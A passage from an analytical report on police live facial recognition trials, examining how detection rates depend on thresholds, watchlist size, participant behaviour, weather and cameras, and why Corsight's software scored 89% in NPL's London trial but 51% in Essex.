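NPL assumes that the detection rate doesn't depend on the length of the list. This is nearly true at a fixed threshold. A longer list can prevent a correct alert only if a stranger's photograph scores higher than the right one, and strangers' photographs scored above 55 on only 0.17% of walks.

Poor images are another matter. Kim, Jain and Liu (2025), in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*, took surveillance footage of 202 people and searched for them in a gallery of good photographs. They then added up to 10,000 strangers to the gallery:

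| People in gallery | Right person ranked first | Detection rate with false alerts held at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 202 | 62.0% | 46.1% |
| 1,202 | 56.1% | 43.7% |
| 5,202 | 51.1% | 40.8% |
| 10,202 | 48.4% | 38.0% |

The middle column falls because the right person often scores so low that some stranger scores higher. The last column falls because more strangers cause more false alerts, so the threshold has to rise to keep them at 1%. The second effect applies to street systems too, so police who want longer watchlists must accept either more false alerts or more misses. For example, to keep Corsight's false alert rate at about 1 in 2,000 while the list grows from 18,000 to 180,000, a force would have to raise the threshold from 50 to 60, and detection would fall from 91.7% to 86.7%.

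*A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) offers a way to forecast the first kind of decline. The law predicts the share of people whom a technique identifies correctly in a gallery known to contain them. It fits a curve with two parameters, one for how much distinguishing information the technique captures on average and one for how unevenly people fall into groups that it cannot tell apart. If a technique is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% among 1,000, the law forecasts about 21% among 10,000.

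When Rocher and colleagues forecast how machine-learning techniques, including face recognition, would perform on a gallery ten times larger, the typical error was about 10 percentage points. For a gallery one hundred times larger, it was 18 points. These forecasts were more accurate than those from the older curve-fitting methods they tried. But their law cannot replace NPL's formula, because the law assumes that the person is in the gallery. The false alert rate covers people who are not on the watchlist, which is almost everyone who walks past a police camera.

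### Why a threshold does not transfer

All these rates come from one algorithm's scores. A similarity score has meaning only within the software that produces it, and is not a probability. Each developer chooses its own scale, and could stretch or squeeze it without changing which faces the software ranks as most alike. Corsight's scores include numbers such as 55 and 63, while NEC's and Cognitec's lie between 0 and 1.

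Essex took its 0.6 threshold from tests of NEC's software, which shows how borrowing a threshold can go wrong. MCTD, a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge, had welcomed those tests. They found no statistically significant variation between groups at 0.6 or above, but that finding applied only to NEC's software.

If the force had read 0.6 as 60 on Corsight's scale, it would have got a different false alert rate than with NEC's software. NPL put the rate for NEC's software at 0.6 as 1 in 6,000 on a list of 10,000 images, Computer Weekly reports. Corsight's rate at 60 scales to about 1 in 36,000 on a list of that length, which is six times lower, though this figure depends on the two alerts from one woman. Cognitec's scale differs even more. At 0.8, which sounds stricter than 0.6, its software wrongly matched 1.5% of men and 3.8% of women in NPL's test against 180,000 images,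 and at 0.9 it wrongly matched nobody.

A force can apply the same target to new software, such as fewer than 1 false alert in 1,000 passages for every group. Testers can then run the software on recorded footage, find the threshold that meets the target on a list like the force's own, and check how many people it detects at that threshold.

Testers have to repeat the measurement when the software changes. Essex Police says its supplier has made improvements in response to the tests and is working on more. NPL tested version Apollo 4, and if the scores shift in a later version, a threshold of 55 may no longer give a false alert rate of 1 in 57,000.

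## How instructions change the behaviour being measured

A detection rate depends on what people do in front of the camera as well as on the software. In the 2022 street trial, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) told its recruits to walk through the zone of recognition as they normally would. They did not need to look at the camera, but were told not to look down at their phones while walking towards it. NPL also asked them not to bunch into one large group, and suggested they could walk in pairs and talk. It neither banned nor suggested hats and sunglasses, and several recruits wore them in the sunshine.

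The advice to spread out made the trial more realistic. Up to 136 recruits a day went round the same short loop, and without that advice they would probably have formed clumps not found on an ordinary street, blocking each other's faces. The phone instruction made the trial less realistic, because many real pedestrians look at their phones, and someone looking down mostly shows the camera the top of their head.

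### The misses that never reach the denominator

NPL notes in a footnote that some people in a real crowd avoid showing their faces, deliberately or by accident, and that its evaluation concentrated on the faces the software processed. Its glossary defines a recognition opportunity as the period when someone moves through the zone facing the camera. If a wanted man looks down at a message all the way through the zone, his passage is therefore left out of the denominator, and the software's failure to spot him does not count as a miss.

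The trial scored the software more strictly than the footnote suggests, counting a logged walk as a miss even if the software had found no face. But the briefing had already made such walks rare. At threshold 40, well below the settings police use, Corsight's software recognised recruits on 95.4% of their walks, so it failed to get a usable view of the face on at most 4.6%. At threshold 55 it missed 10.7%. On more than half of those missed walks, the software had matched the face to the right person, but with a score between 40 and 55.

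Wanted people have had no such briefing. Suppose they present their faces properly on a share *p* of their passages, and the software detects a share *d* of the faces they present. If it never recognises anyone who doesn't present their face, then:

overall detection rate = *p* × *d*

With *d* at 89% and *p* at 70%, the overall rate is about 62%. The 70% is only an illustration, since police don't know how wanted people hold their heads. If the software also recognised a fifth of the badly presented faces, the overall rate would be 68%. Even if just one wanted person in 13 kept their face from the camera, detection would fall by as much as it does when a force raises the threshold from 45 to 60.

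The recognition rate depends heavily on who is counted in the denominator. Suppose 100 wanted people come down a street. Ten notice the police van and turn off, 20 walk through the zone with their faces down or covered, and 70 present their faces, of whom the software recognises 62.

| Who counts | People | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Those who pass through the zone facing the camera | 70 | 89% |
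| Those who pass through the zone | 90 | 69% |
| All who come down the street | 100 | 62% |

The top row follows NPL's glossary. The middle row follows the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), which defines the detection rate as a proportion of all known passes through the zone by people on the watchlist, whichever way they were facing. A force that quotes NPL's 89% as its detection rate in the College's sense is assuming that wanted people walk through the zone the way NPL's recruits did.

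A tester can follow the international standards and still leave hidden faces out. The biometrics vocabulary in ISO/IEC (2022) defines a "failure to acquire" as a case where a system does not get a sample good enough to compare. The false non-match rate, the usual measure of misses in one-to-one comparisons, covers only completed comparisons. Failures to acquire are counted in a separate rate, and the experimenter specifies which attempts count towards it.

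NPL could estimate *p* for ordinary pedestrians from the video it already has. Staff could watch a random sample of the 132,000 passers-by and note how many showed their faces, without identifying anyone. This would not establish *p* for wanted people, who may have reasons to behave differently.

### Cooperative, indifferent and evasive subjects

ISO/IEC classifies subjects by motive. A *cooperative* subject wants to help the system capture a usable sample, an *indifferent* subject does not care whether it does, and an *uncooperative*, or evasive, subject wants to make the capture fail. A cooperative person may still perform the task badly, and a system can recognise someone who gives it no help.

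ISO/IEC distinguishes an avoider, who stays out of the system's reach, from a concealer, who goes past the sensor without revealing their features. In the example above, the ten who turned off are avoiders and are not counted in either of the first two rows. Any concealers among the 20 stay in the College's denominator and lower the rate. ISO/IEC also notes that a system may be unable to tell deliberate interference from an innocent failure to follow the rules. For example, someone may cover their chin with a scarf to avoid being recognised or because they have a cold.

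NPL's recruits had agreed to help, but their instructions were to walk like people who were indifferent to the cameras. Most passers-by probably are indifferent. People on a watchlist are likely to be a mixture. Someone who doesn't know there is a warrant for their arrest has no reason to hide and will walk like anybody else, while someone who has dodged the police for a year may look out for cameras. NPL's 89% detection rate could be nearly right for the first person and far too high for the second, so a force's real detection rate depends partly on which kind of people it puts on its list.

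ISO/IEC adds that people can be uncooperative only if they know a system is collecting their data. British police use live facial recognition openly, so a wanted person often has the chance to find out that it is in use.

Some people who cover their faces are not wanted by the police. The Register (2019), a technology news site, reported that the Metropolitan Police had fined a man for covering his face during a test of LFR in London. If he was not on the watchlist, covering his face had no effect on the detection rate. His case also suggests that hiding from the software can draw the attention of officers nearby, so some people who hide may be caught without any alert, though one case is not enough to tell how often this happens.

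### Being a good subject

People who agree to take part in an experiment will do a great deal for the experimenter. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, described asking some acquaintances for a favour and then telling them it was to do five push-ups. They typically asked "Why?", while people who had agreed to take part in a brief experiment typically answered the same request with "Where?" In another pilot, participants received about 2,000 sheets of additions and were told to keep working until the experimenter returned. The experimenter gave up before they did, after five and a half hours. Orne called this work highly informal, with three or four people in each group.

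Orne used the term *demand characteristics* for all the cues from which participants can work out what an experiment is meant to show. Participants want to help the study succeed, so they tend to behave in ways that support the hypothesis, largely without realising it. He thought that no experiment with people could be free of such cues.

Participants in a trial of facial recognition can easily tell what is being tested. NPL's recruits had signed a form about police facial recognition, posed for a custody-style photograph and put on a numbered badge before they walked past the cameras. A recruit who wants to help will keep their head up, which raises the detection rate. Most of NPL's recruits were also actors and extras, whose work involves following directions. The College of Policing suggests using police officers or staff for such tests, and they would presumably be even keener to help.

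The effect could also go the other way. Orne suspected that when the purpose of an experiment is too obvious, participants overcompensate in trying to be honest. A recruit might avoid glancing at the camera so as not to make the test too easy. Others may enjoy beating a police system. Orne's account also relies on students who hope that science will succeed, and an extra earning £50 may not care. The net effect is probably upwards, but there is no good basis for estimating its size.

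Orne asked participants afterwards what they thought the experiment was for, and checked whether their answers predicted their behaviour. He warned that both the experimenter and the participant have an interest in the participant appearing naive. Testers of LFR could do better by randomising the briefing, giving half the recruits the phone instruction and telling the other half only where to start and finish. This would require only a second briefing sheet, and the difference between the two detection rates would measure the effect of the instruction. It would not measure the effect of knowing about the trial, because both halves would know.

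### Being watched, and getting used to it

*All eyes on you* (Friesen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured how an audience affects the way people walk. Healthy young adults walked up and down a laboratory with no researchers present, with two, and with six to ten, whom they believed to be experts examining their gait. Their average speed rose from 1.16 metres per second with no audience to 1.19 with the small one and 1.22 with the large one.

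Someone who walks faster spends less time in the recognition zone and gives the software fewer frames, so this effect should lower detection slightly. A 5% increase in speed shortens the time spent in a three-metre zone by only about an eighth of a second. The participants wore motion sensors even when nobody else was in the room, so the experiment measured the effect of an audience, not the full effect of knowing they were being measured.

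Awareness of the camera matters mostly because it affects what people choose to do. A recruit who knows the camera is there may look up at it, while a fugitive who knows may look away, so awareness can raise the detection rate in a trial and lower it in public use.

Hospitals face a similar problem when they measure how often staff clean their hands, because people behave better when they know someone is watching. Researchers call this the Hawthorne effect. In *Strategies to prevent healthcare-associated infections through hand hygiene* (2022), US infection-control specialists advise against using openly observed rates to represent routine care, but accept open observation as a way to check technique. Similarly, street trials with briefed recruits seem to be good evidence of how software handles a visible face, but poor evidence of how often people keep their faces visible. Secret observers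 only partly solve the problem in hospitals, because the bias can return once staff notice them.

Repetition also changes behaviour. ISO/IEC calls people *habituated* when they are very familiar with the capture process, and NPL's recruits each went through it ten times. In the walking study, people slowed by 0.03 metres per second between the first and last strides of a trial, as much as they had sped up when two researchers were present. Friesen and colleagues took this as evidence that the effect of being watched fades as people get used to it. NPL's recruits probably didn't become careless from boredom after ten walks, given how long Orne's participants kept adding numbers. But a recruit might learn where the camera is and which path through the crowd gives it a clear view, and that would raise the detection rate.

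NPL could use its log to compare the recruits' first walks with their tenth. If detection rose, the first walks would better indicate the detection rate for a passer-by who meets the camera once. With only about 400 first walks, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the comparison would reveal only a large trend.

Habituation probably helps wanted people evade the police, because they learn where the van stands when police regularly deploy it in the same place. ISO/IEC notes that people can also become habituated by watching others.

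### Volunteers in disguise

Most trials with instructed participants leave out people who are trying to avoid recognition. Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026), in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, put volunteers in that role. In their main experiment, 39 people approached a camera with and without disguises, and the researchers ran several open-source recognition systems on the video. The disguises lowered accuracy overall, by differing amounts. Systems from 2024 did substantially better than those the team had tested in 2023 but still made errors on disguised faces. Adding 3,000 strangers to the gallery made little difference for undisguised faces but a much larger difference for some disguised ones.

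Disguises also increased how often a system mistook a volunteer for someone else. Hiding can therefore cause false alerts as well as misses, and a trial in which nobody hides will not measure these errors.

Researchers usually study evasion by altering stored images digitally, which is cheaper than recruiting people. Petrelli and colleagues concluded that these alterations work well in digital tests but do not capture the complexity of live recognition, where people move and conditions vary. Some approaches that had succeeded in earlier digital studies failed when the team tried physical versions in person. Digital tests can therefore make evasion look easier than it is.

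The study is a limited guide to police systems. The sample was small, with only eight Black and nine brown participants. The team avoided commercial software to protect the volunteers' privacy, so the results may not apply to the products that police buy. The main experiment also used a well-lit frontal camera at a gate, the easiest of the settings the team had tried. The volunteers still cooperated by walking up to the camera when asked, whereas a real evader could take another street.

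### What the instructions buy

To know who has passed the camera, testers have to tell recruits to walk through the zone and scan their badges. They don't need the phone instruction for this, because a recruit who stared at a phone for the whole walk would still have scanned their badge.

The phone instruction makes more sense as a way to keep comparisons between groups fair, which was NPL's main purpose. If teenagers looked at their phones more than pensioners did, the software would seem worse at recognising young faces.

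The distortion may be small for indifferent people. A camera films someone for several seconds and needs only a few good views, so a glance up from the phone may be enough. If 15% of indifferent passers-by look down and the software recognises them half as often as everyone else, the detection rate falls from 89% to 82%. If half of a group of evasive people hide their faces successfully, it falls to about 45%. These shares are invented, but the gap between the two rates would remain under most plausible alternatives.

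The false alert rate needs less correction for behaviour. Unless they disguise their faces, recruits cannot make themselves look more or less like a stranger on the watchlist, and a face the camera never captures cannot set off an alert.

Testers could get some evidence on evasion by paying recruits a bonus for every walk that did not set off an alert and leaving them to work out how. The recruits would then have a motive closer to that of someone who does not want to be found, though they would have far less at stake than a real fugitive. Police would have a second detection rate to compare with the 89%.

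## When a detection rate carries over to another place

Even a detection rate measured on recruits who try to hide would describe only the streets and days of the trial. A police force in another town wants to know the rate for its own streets and weather. Whether it can use the trial's figure depends on whether the differences between the two places affect the software.

### The transport formula

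Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when researchers can apply a result from one population to another. They start with a randomised trial in Los Angeles that estimates a treatment's effect in every age group. New Yorkers are older on average, so the overall effect in Los Angeles would be wrong for New York. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, researchers can weight the trial's effect for each age group by that group's share of New York's population and add up the results.

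The same calculation works for a detection rate. Let *z* stand for the conditions when someone on the watchlist walks past, such as the light, the crowd and the angle of the camera. Then:

detection rate in the new place = Σ over *z* of (trial's detection rate under *z*) × (share of passages under *z* in the new place)

If the detection rate in a trial is 95% on quiet pavements and 80% on crowded ones, a police force that expects 30% of passages to happen in crowds should predict an overall rate of 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 80%, or 90.5%.

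The formula holds only if testers tried every condition that occurs in the new place, and nothing outside *z* both affects detection and differs between the places. Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of variables that meets the second requirement *S-admissible*, where S marks whatever differs between the populations.

When testers have skipped a condition, the formula gives only a range. Suppose 40% of a force's passages happen after dark, and the rest happen in conditions like those in which NPL measured a rate of 89.3% for Corsight's software. Daytime contributes 0.6 × 89.3%, or about 54 points. Without evidence about the night, the rate after dark could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the overall rate is somewhere between 54% and 94%.

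### Five summer days

At threshold 55, Corsight's detection rate ranged from 84.2% on 7 July in Oxford Street to 93.3% on 28 July in Piccadilly Circus. NPL found this variation between days statistically significant (p = 0.001). The rate varied slightly less between demographic groups, from 86.5% for white men to 94.3% for Black men, and that variation was not statistically significant.

The overall figure of 89.3% is itself a weighted average of the five days, in which 28 July counts for a third because a third of the walks took place then. Other weights give other predictions:

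| Weighting of the five days | Predicted detection rate |
|---|---|
| By number of recruits' walks, as in NPL's figure | 89.3% |
| Equal weight for each day | 89.0% |
| By estimated size of the crowd | 88.7% |
| Oxford Street days only, by walks | 86.5% |

The top three rows barely differ, so the choice of weights matters little for a force whose streets resemble a mixture of all five days. But any weighted average of these days must fall between the lowest rate, 84.2%, and the highest, 93.3%, so it could not have produced the 51% found in a separate trial of the same algorithm in Essex.

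NPL's standard error of 0.9 points describes the recruits' performance over these five days. It understates the uncertainty in predicting the rate on another day, even a similar one, because conditions vary from day to day. The daily rates have a standard deviation of about 4 points. If the five days were a random sample of sunny summer days in city centres, the 95% prediction interval for a similar trial on a sixth such day would be roughly 77% to 100%. Most of that width comes from the variation between days, so even a trial that covered hundreds of such days would leave an interval of about 81% to 97% for the next one.

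It is also unclear which conditions made the detection rate differ between days. The street can't be the whole explanation, because the rate in Oxford Street rose from 84% to 91% within a week. Crowd size doesn't explain it either, because detection was nine percentage points higher on 28 July, when NPL estimated that about 4,000 people an hour passed, than on 7 July, when it estimated about 3,400.

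NPL notes that more Black recruits attended on 28 July than on the other dates. The detection rate was 90.8% for Black recruits and 87.6% for white recruits, so ethnicity alone would explain only about three of the nine points, even if everyone had been Black on one day and white on the other. Black recruits may also have been detected more often partly because many of them came on the easiest day. NPL could separate the two effects by comparing groups within each day.

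### Same label, different condition

Weighting by the wrong variable can give a worse answer than not weighting. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the researchers in Los Angeles recorded language proficiency instead of age. Proficiency does not affect how people respond to the treatment, but it is correlated with age, which does. If New Yorkers learn the language younger and the two cities have the same age distribution, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and weighting by proficiency would make it wrong. If New Yorkers are older, the result does need adjusting, but the proficiency data look the same in both cases.

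"Sunny" is a similar label, because it covers both a pavement where the sun lights the faces of people walking towards the camera and one where the sun is behind them and their faces are in shadow. Variables closer to the image, such as the brightness of the face and the number of pixels between the eyes, are safer choices for *z*.

Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, distinguishes the claim "it works somewhere", which a good trial can establish, from the claim "it will work for us". A cause usually has an effect only when certain other conditions, called *support factors*, are present, and a trial's average result depends on the mix of those factors among its participants. Cartwright expects that other populations will seldom have the same mix.

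Her main case is a nutrition programme that taught mothers about feeding and supplied extra food. It succeeded in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, but after six years in Bangladesh, malnutrition was as common in programme areas as elsewhere. The project's food had added to children's meals in India, but families in Bangladesh often gave it in place of the usual meal. Men in Bangladesh did the shopping, and in many households the mother-in-law ran the kitchen.

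"Reference photograph" can be misread in the same way. In NPL's trial it meant a picture taken under studio conditions on the day of the walk. On a police watchlist it may mean a custody picture from years ago. A force can therefore follow the trial's procedure exactly, with a watchlist, a camera and a threshold of 55, and still use the system under conditions the trial didn't test.

The formula cannot resolve this objection, because somebody must already know which variables matter. Pearl and Bareinboim accept that their method requires the analyst to know, at least roughly, where two populations may differ, and that no result carries over if they might differ in every respect. The formula does make the assumption precise enough for others to challenge. Cartwright points out that evaluators learned about the mothers-in-law from anthropological literature. For a street camera, the equivalent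 knowledge would come from officers and engineers who know the site.

Cartwright also argues that a policymaker should look for a good mix of support factors rather than copy the trial's mix. Police have unusual freedom to do so, since they choose the street, the hour and the position of the camera. A force can avoid conditions in which the software does badly, provided that somebody has measured how it performs in them.

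### What the recordings left out

The five days covered a narrow range of conditions. Most of the missing conditions probably make 89% too high an estimate for other places, but some do not.

| | In the trial | Likely effect of a change on detection |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Bright and sunny every day | Lower in rain, with hoods and umbrellas; possibly higher under cloud |
| Light | Daytime in July and August | Lower at night |
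| Reference photographs | Taken the same day, without glasses or masks | Lower with older or poorer pictures |
| Cameras | Two, covering the zone together | Lower with one camera, or with a higher one |

Cloudy weather might help because fewer people would wear sunglasses and sunhats, and there would be fewer hard shadows. The police standard for custody photographs requires diffuse light for a similar reason.

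The age of the photographs may matter more. In their history of the field, Kim and colleagues quote a 1966 paper by Bledsoe, Chan and Bisson that listed ageing among the main difficulties, along with head rotation, lighting and expression. Recruits had the same haircut, beard and weight on the day of the walks as in their reference pictures.

Without filming another street, NPL could test how a four-year gap between photograph and video affects detection. If some of the 401 recruits agreed to be photographed again, NPL could put the 2026 pictures on the watchlist, replay the 2022 video and measure the drop in detection.

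The two cameras also helped the software, since some recruits appeared in both videos and NPL counted a match in either. The only real variation came in Cardiff, when a single camera replaced the broken ones. Corsight's software still recognised recruits on 91% of walks over the whole day, but NPL gives no separate figure for that camera's footage.

### Experiments on damaged images

Researchers degrade images on purpose to learn how much bad conditions matter. For *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), Cuellar, To and Mehrotra used synthetic faces, because software can blur or rotate thousands of them by an exact amount. They generated 50,000 faces and drew a gallery of 167 to match the US population by sex and race. They then searched the gallery for 167 degraded faces, 83 of which belonged to people in the gallery, and repeated the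 procedure 256 times. Each test changed one property of the picture: contrast, brightness, motion blur, pose or resolution. They matched the faces with the open-source algorithm ArcFace, using the threshold its developers recommend.

Misses increased as the pictures got worse, most of all with blur and low resolution and less with changes in brightness and contrast. False matches were most common near the original quality and mostly became rarer as quality fell, probably because a clear picture raises the similarity scores of wrong people as well as right ones. But low contrast and excessive brightness could produce many false matches. The highest false match rate was about a twentieth of the highest miss rate.

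A force that uses the software in a sunny July and then in a dark November should therefore expect more misses in November, and perhaps fewer false alerts. A lack of false alerts at night would not show that the software was working.

As image quality fell, differences between groups in false matches shrank, but differences in misses grew, with Black and Asian women missed more often than others. NPL found no significant difference in detection between groups at threshold 55, but it tested only well-lit faces, so its finding may not hold after dark.

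The sizes of these effects are hard to apply to a street. Each degraded face was an edited copy of the picture in the gallery, so the tests left out ageing and changes of expression, and misses would be more frequent in real use. Cuellar and colleagues also changed one property at a time, whereas an image of someone hurrying past a camera at dusk is dark, blurred and taken from an angle at once. They conclude that facial recognition remains more accurate than many traditional forensic methods even in the worst conditions. That conclusion goes beyond their evidence, because the facial recognition error rates they compare with those for fingerprints and firearms come from high-quality images.

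*City Sentinel* (2026), which describes a prototype surveillance system, gives a rough figure for dim light. The system matched enrolled people 91.2% of the time in good frontal light, about 75% in dim light and 52% when something such as a mask covered part of the face. Its false positive rate of 2.1% would be far too high for a street, so only the proportions are useful here. If Corsight's software lost the same proportion in dim light, its rate would fall from 89% to about 73%, and the force with 40% of its passages after dark would detect about 83% overall. Both figures are guesses because the ratio comes from a different system, but 73% is a better guess for the night than 89%.

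### Measuring the new street

A force need not guess how well a system will perform in its own conditions. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (2021) shows that researchers can estimate many common measures of a model's performance in a new population without any results from it. They use results from the old population and the characteristics of the new one. The variables that matter are *prediction error modifiers*, which affect how well the model performs.

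For a street camera, the force could film the new site for a week with the camera it intends to use and record the size, angle, sharpness and brightness of each face, without identifying anyone. To estimate the detection rate there, it would then weight the software's detection rate at each level of quality by how often that level occurred.

NPL would have to publish detection rates by image quality, but it currently gives them by day and by demographic group. Staff would also have to count the people whose faces the software never found, because the weights would otherwise omit them.

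The two places may also differ in ways nobody measured, such as how wanted people hold their heads. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023) proposes varying the assumed size of such a difference to find how large it must be to change the conclusion. The method uses an exponential tilt, which for a yes-or-no outcome multiplies the odds by a constant. At a detection rate of 89.3%, the odds of a miss are about 0.12 to 1. If an unmeasured factor doubled those odds, detection would fall to 81%, and if it tripled them, to 74%. A force that needs to detect at least 80% of wanted people can ask its engineers whether a doubling is plausible on that street.

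### Faces the software has already seen

Results can also fail to carry over because the software has met the test faces before. *Contamination at the Operating Point* measured this by keeping a model fixed and removing from the test set the people who also appeared in its training data. The table gives the share of matching pairs that the model missed, at thresholds that produce a given false match rate:

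| False match rate | Misses, all test faces | Misses, faces new to the model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46% | 1.65% | 3.6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.71% | 4.49% | 6.3 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.38% | 19.14% | 13.9 |

Removing the same number of people at random made almost no difference. A model is trained to separate the people in its training data, so they rarely get high scores against one another. The tester can then set a low threshold, which reduces misses, and still have few false matches. Among people outside the training data, lookalikes score higher, so the tester has to raise the threshold. This effect grows as the target rate of false matches becomes stricter, and police use very strict rates.

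The test set was an extreme case, since 89% of its people seemed to be in the training data. For IJB-C, a common benchmark, manual checks suggested an overlap of about 10%, so its scores are presumably less inflated.

Whether the people in a test collection were also in the training data depends mainly on where their photos came from. In two collections of masked faces gathered online from lists of Chinese celebrities, 60% and 49% of the people appeared to be in the training data. In three collections of photos taken by the collections' own makers, the share was between zero and 0.3%. NPL photographed its own recruits, so its collection should have little overlap with the training data. But most of the recruits came from acting agencies, and actors are more likely than most people to have portraits online. If a developer had trained on some of them, misses would look rarer than they are for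 unseen people, even at a fixed threshold such as 55. In the experiment, unseen people had about 3.4 times as many misses as seen people at the same threshold.

Even if no image leaks, a supplier that adjusts its software after each result and retests it on the same 401 people can also gradually tune it to them. This risk is lower for the test of Apollo 4 than it would be for a test of a later version on the same recordings.

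### Ranking products by benchmark

Canmetin and colleagues argue that benchmarks lack most of the conditions found on a street. NIST, the US standards institute, has added webcam pictures from service desks, which now make up 14% of its test images, but conditions at a service desk are still very different from those on a rainy pavement. A survey by Kim and colleagues reports a miss rate of 0.13% for the best systems when they search 12.4 million people to match visa and border photographs. On surveillance footage, the same survey reports a detection rate of 46% with only 202 people in the gallery. The critics are right that the miss rate on visa and border photographs cannot predict the detection rate on surveillance footage.

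However, a force cannot work out from their list of problems how far its own detection rate will fall. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers find it safer to cite threats to a result than to state the assumptions under which it would hold, because citing threats looks prudent and explicit assumptions invite criticism. Canmetin and colleagues go beyond citing threats by calling for tests tailored to each use and for independent access to deployment data, which could supply the information needed to estimate the fall.

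Canmetin and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for comparing models and tracking progress. A benchmark can show which of two products is better when one beats the other under every condition, because that product will then win in any mixture of those conditions. When each wins under some conditions, the order depends on the mixture. This applies to NEC's and Corsight's software, which each beat the other on some of NPL's five days.

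The experiment on overlapping faces in *Contamination at the Operating Point* had a similar result. On all the test faces, the paper's best model missed less than a third as many matches as a public rival at a false match rate of 1 in a million. On unseen faces, it missed about two-thirds as many. On synthetic faces, which no model had trained on, the rival was slightly better at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and clearly worse at 1 in 100 million.

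A large gap on a benchmark is therefore a good reason to reject the weaker product, but a small gap between two leading products is not a good basis for choosing one. A force could use a benchmark to cut a long list of products to three or four, then compare those at the false alert rate it intends to allow, using recordings of recruited participants made on its own streets with its own cameras.

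## One algorithm, two trials: 89% and 51%

In February 2025, Essex Police commissioned a similar trial, but of only one product. Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge had 188 paid actors walk past the force's cameras in Chelmsford during a real deployment. At the force's usual threshold of 55, Corsight's software recognised 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, Biometric Update reports. When NPL replayed its 2022 street recordings at the same threshold, the software recognised recruits on 89.3% of their walks.

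Sampling error cannot explain a gap of 39 percentage points. The Cambridge sample had 2,251 observations, according to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*, or about 12 for each actor. Even if each actor's 12 walks counted as a single observation, the standard error would be under four points. The gap is also far larger than the usual variation between days, since NPL's results from five days suggest that a sixth similar day would have a rate between 77% and 100%. A force that had used NPL's figure to predict Chelmsford would have expected 107 misses in every 1,000 passages by wanted people, whereas the Cambridge figure implies 493.

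### Two similar designs

*Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) describes the Cambridge trial as a broad replication of NPL's 2022 trial of the NEC software. Jennings is the Essex detective superintendent who authorises the force's deployments.

| | NPL | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Place and season | London and Cardiff, July and August 2022 | Chelmsford, February 2025 |
| Participants | 401 | 188 |
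| Passages | 3,988 | 2,251 |
| Cameras | Two covering the zone, set up for NEC's software | The force's own, on marked vans |
| Detection rate at threshold 55 | 89.3% | 50.7% |
| Black participants' lead over white ones in detection | 3 points, not significant | About 10 points, significant |

In the impact assessment, Jennings gives NPL's 89% but omits the 50.7% from the summary of the Cambridge results, and writes that both evaluations showed strong overall performance. A reader of that document would not learn that the two trials gave different estimates of how many wanted people the system misses.

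### Where 39 points could have gone

The odds of a miss were about 0.12 to 1 in NPL's test and 0.97 to 1 in Chelmsford, or eight times as high. None of the likely causes of the difference has a measured effect nearly that large.

**Crowding** is the easiest to rule out as the main cause. In NPL's trial, the NEC software's detection rate fell from 91% to 85% in the busiest periods, which roughly doubles the odds of a miss. Chelmsford was probably no busier than Oxford Street, since the 16 deployments that Essex Police lists on its website each scanned between 1,000 and 33,000 faces, while NPL estimated crowds of 7,000 to 38,000.

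**Counting** could have contributed to the gap. The Essex system may ignore repeat alerts on the same person for a short time, as the police system did in 2022. If so, and if the researchers counted live alerts, actors who looped round too quickly would have produced false misses, but this is a guess. Counting a walk as a miss when the software found no face would not explain the gap, because NPL did that too. For missing faces alone to lower the rate from 89% to 51%, the cameras would have had to get no usable view on 43% of passages, compared with at most 4.6% in NPL's test.

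The cameras are a more likely explanation for the gap. A van can only stop where there is room for it, which limits the angle and distance from which its cameras see the pavement. Jennings records that after August 2025 the supplier made it easier to manage the settings of each group of cameras, for example when adding wide lenses. The force also raised the minimum size for a live face to trigger recognition from 50 pixels to 60. In a face 50 pixels wide, the eyes are about 22 pixels apart, a third of the lowest figure OSAC gives for reliable recognition. This suggests the force had been working with very small faces, though it doesn't show how many of the Chelmsford actors' faces were that small. NEC's software also missed many matches in Cardiff when faces were smaller.

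The reference photographs may have been worse than NPL's. Actors have no custody pictures in police files, so the researchers must have photographed them or asked them for photographs. Ageing could be part of the explanation only if the pictures were old, such as old casting portraits. The Essex system also accepted poor images at the time. The force traced a false alert in October 2024 to a thumbnail that someone had uploaded instead of the original picture, and it began rejecting faces less than 100 pixels wide only after the trial.

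**The software version** may have differed between the trials. NPL tested Apollo 4, but the impact assessment does not name the version used in Chelmsford. Jennings dates the NPL test to 21 May 2025, about three months after the Chelmsford trial. An update would have had to remove nearly four-fifths of the misses to account for the whole gap, which is a lot for three months.

**The season** probably contributed. People wear hoods and scarves in February, and the light is weaker than in July. The Cambridge team examined whether covered faces explained the differences between groups, and Essex Police reports that both studies found that environmental conditions affected detection. This explanation has the most direct support in the documents, but they do not give the size of the effect.

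The gap may have several causes. If five separate differences between the trials each raised the odds of a miss by half, together they would multiply those odds by about 7.6 and lower NPL's 89% to 52%.

The researchers could narrow down the cause using scores they should already have, since they reported detection at several thresholds and so must have recorded matches that scored below 55. If most of the missed actors matched their own photographs with scores of 45 to 54, the problem is image quality or the software. If most produced no match at all, the problem is the cameras' coverage or the counting. Running Apollo 4 on the Chelmsford video would then test whether the software version was responsible, if anyone kept the video, since the force normally deletes footage within 31 days.

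#### A replay in Southend

On 19 October 2024, the force's cameras in Southend scanned 39,401 faces against a watchlist of 1,322 people and raised five alerts, one of them false. When staff later replayed the footage at a threshold of 40, the software flagged the same five people and four more. Jennings writes that the four appeared to be on the watchlist, though this was not conclusive.

If all four were genuine, the software could recognise eight wanted people at a threshold of 40 but had caught only four of them at 55. In NPL's test, 94% of the walks recognised at 40 were also recognised at 55. At that rate, the chance of missing four or more out of eight would be about 1 in 1,000, so Southend would resemble Chelmsford much more than Oxford Street.

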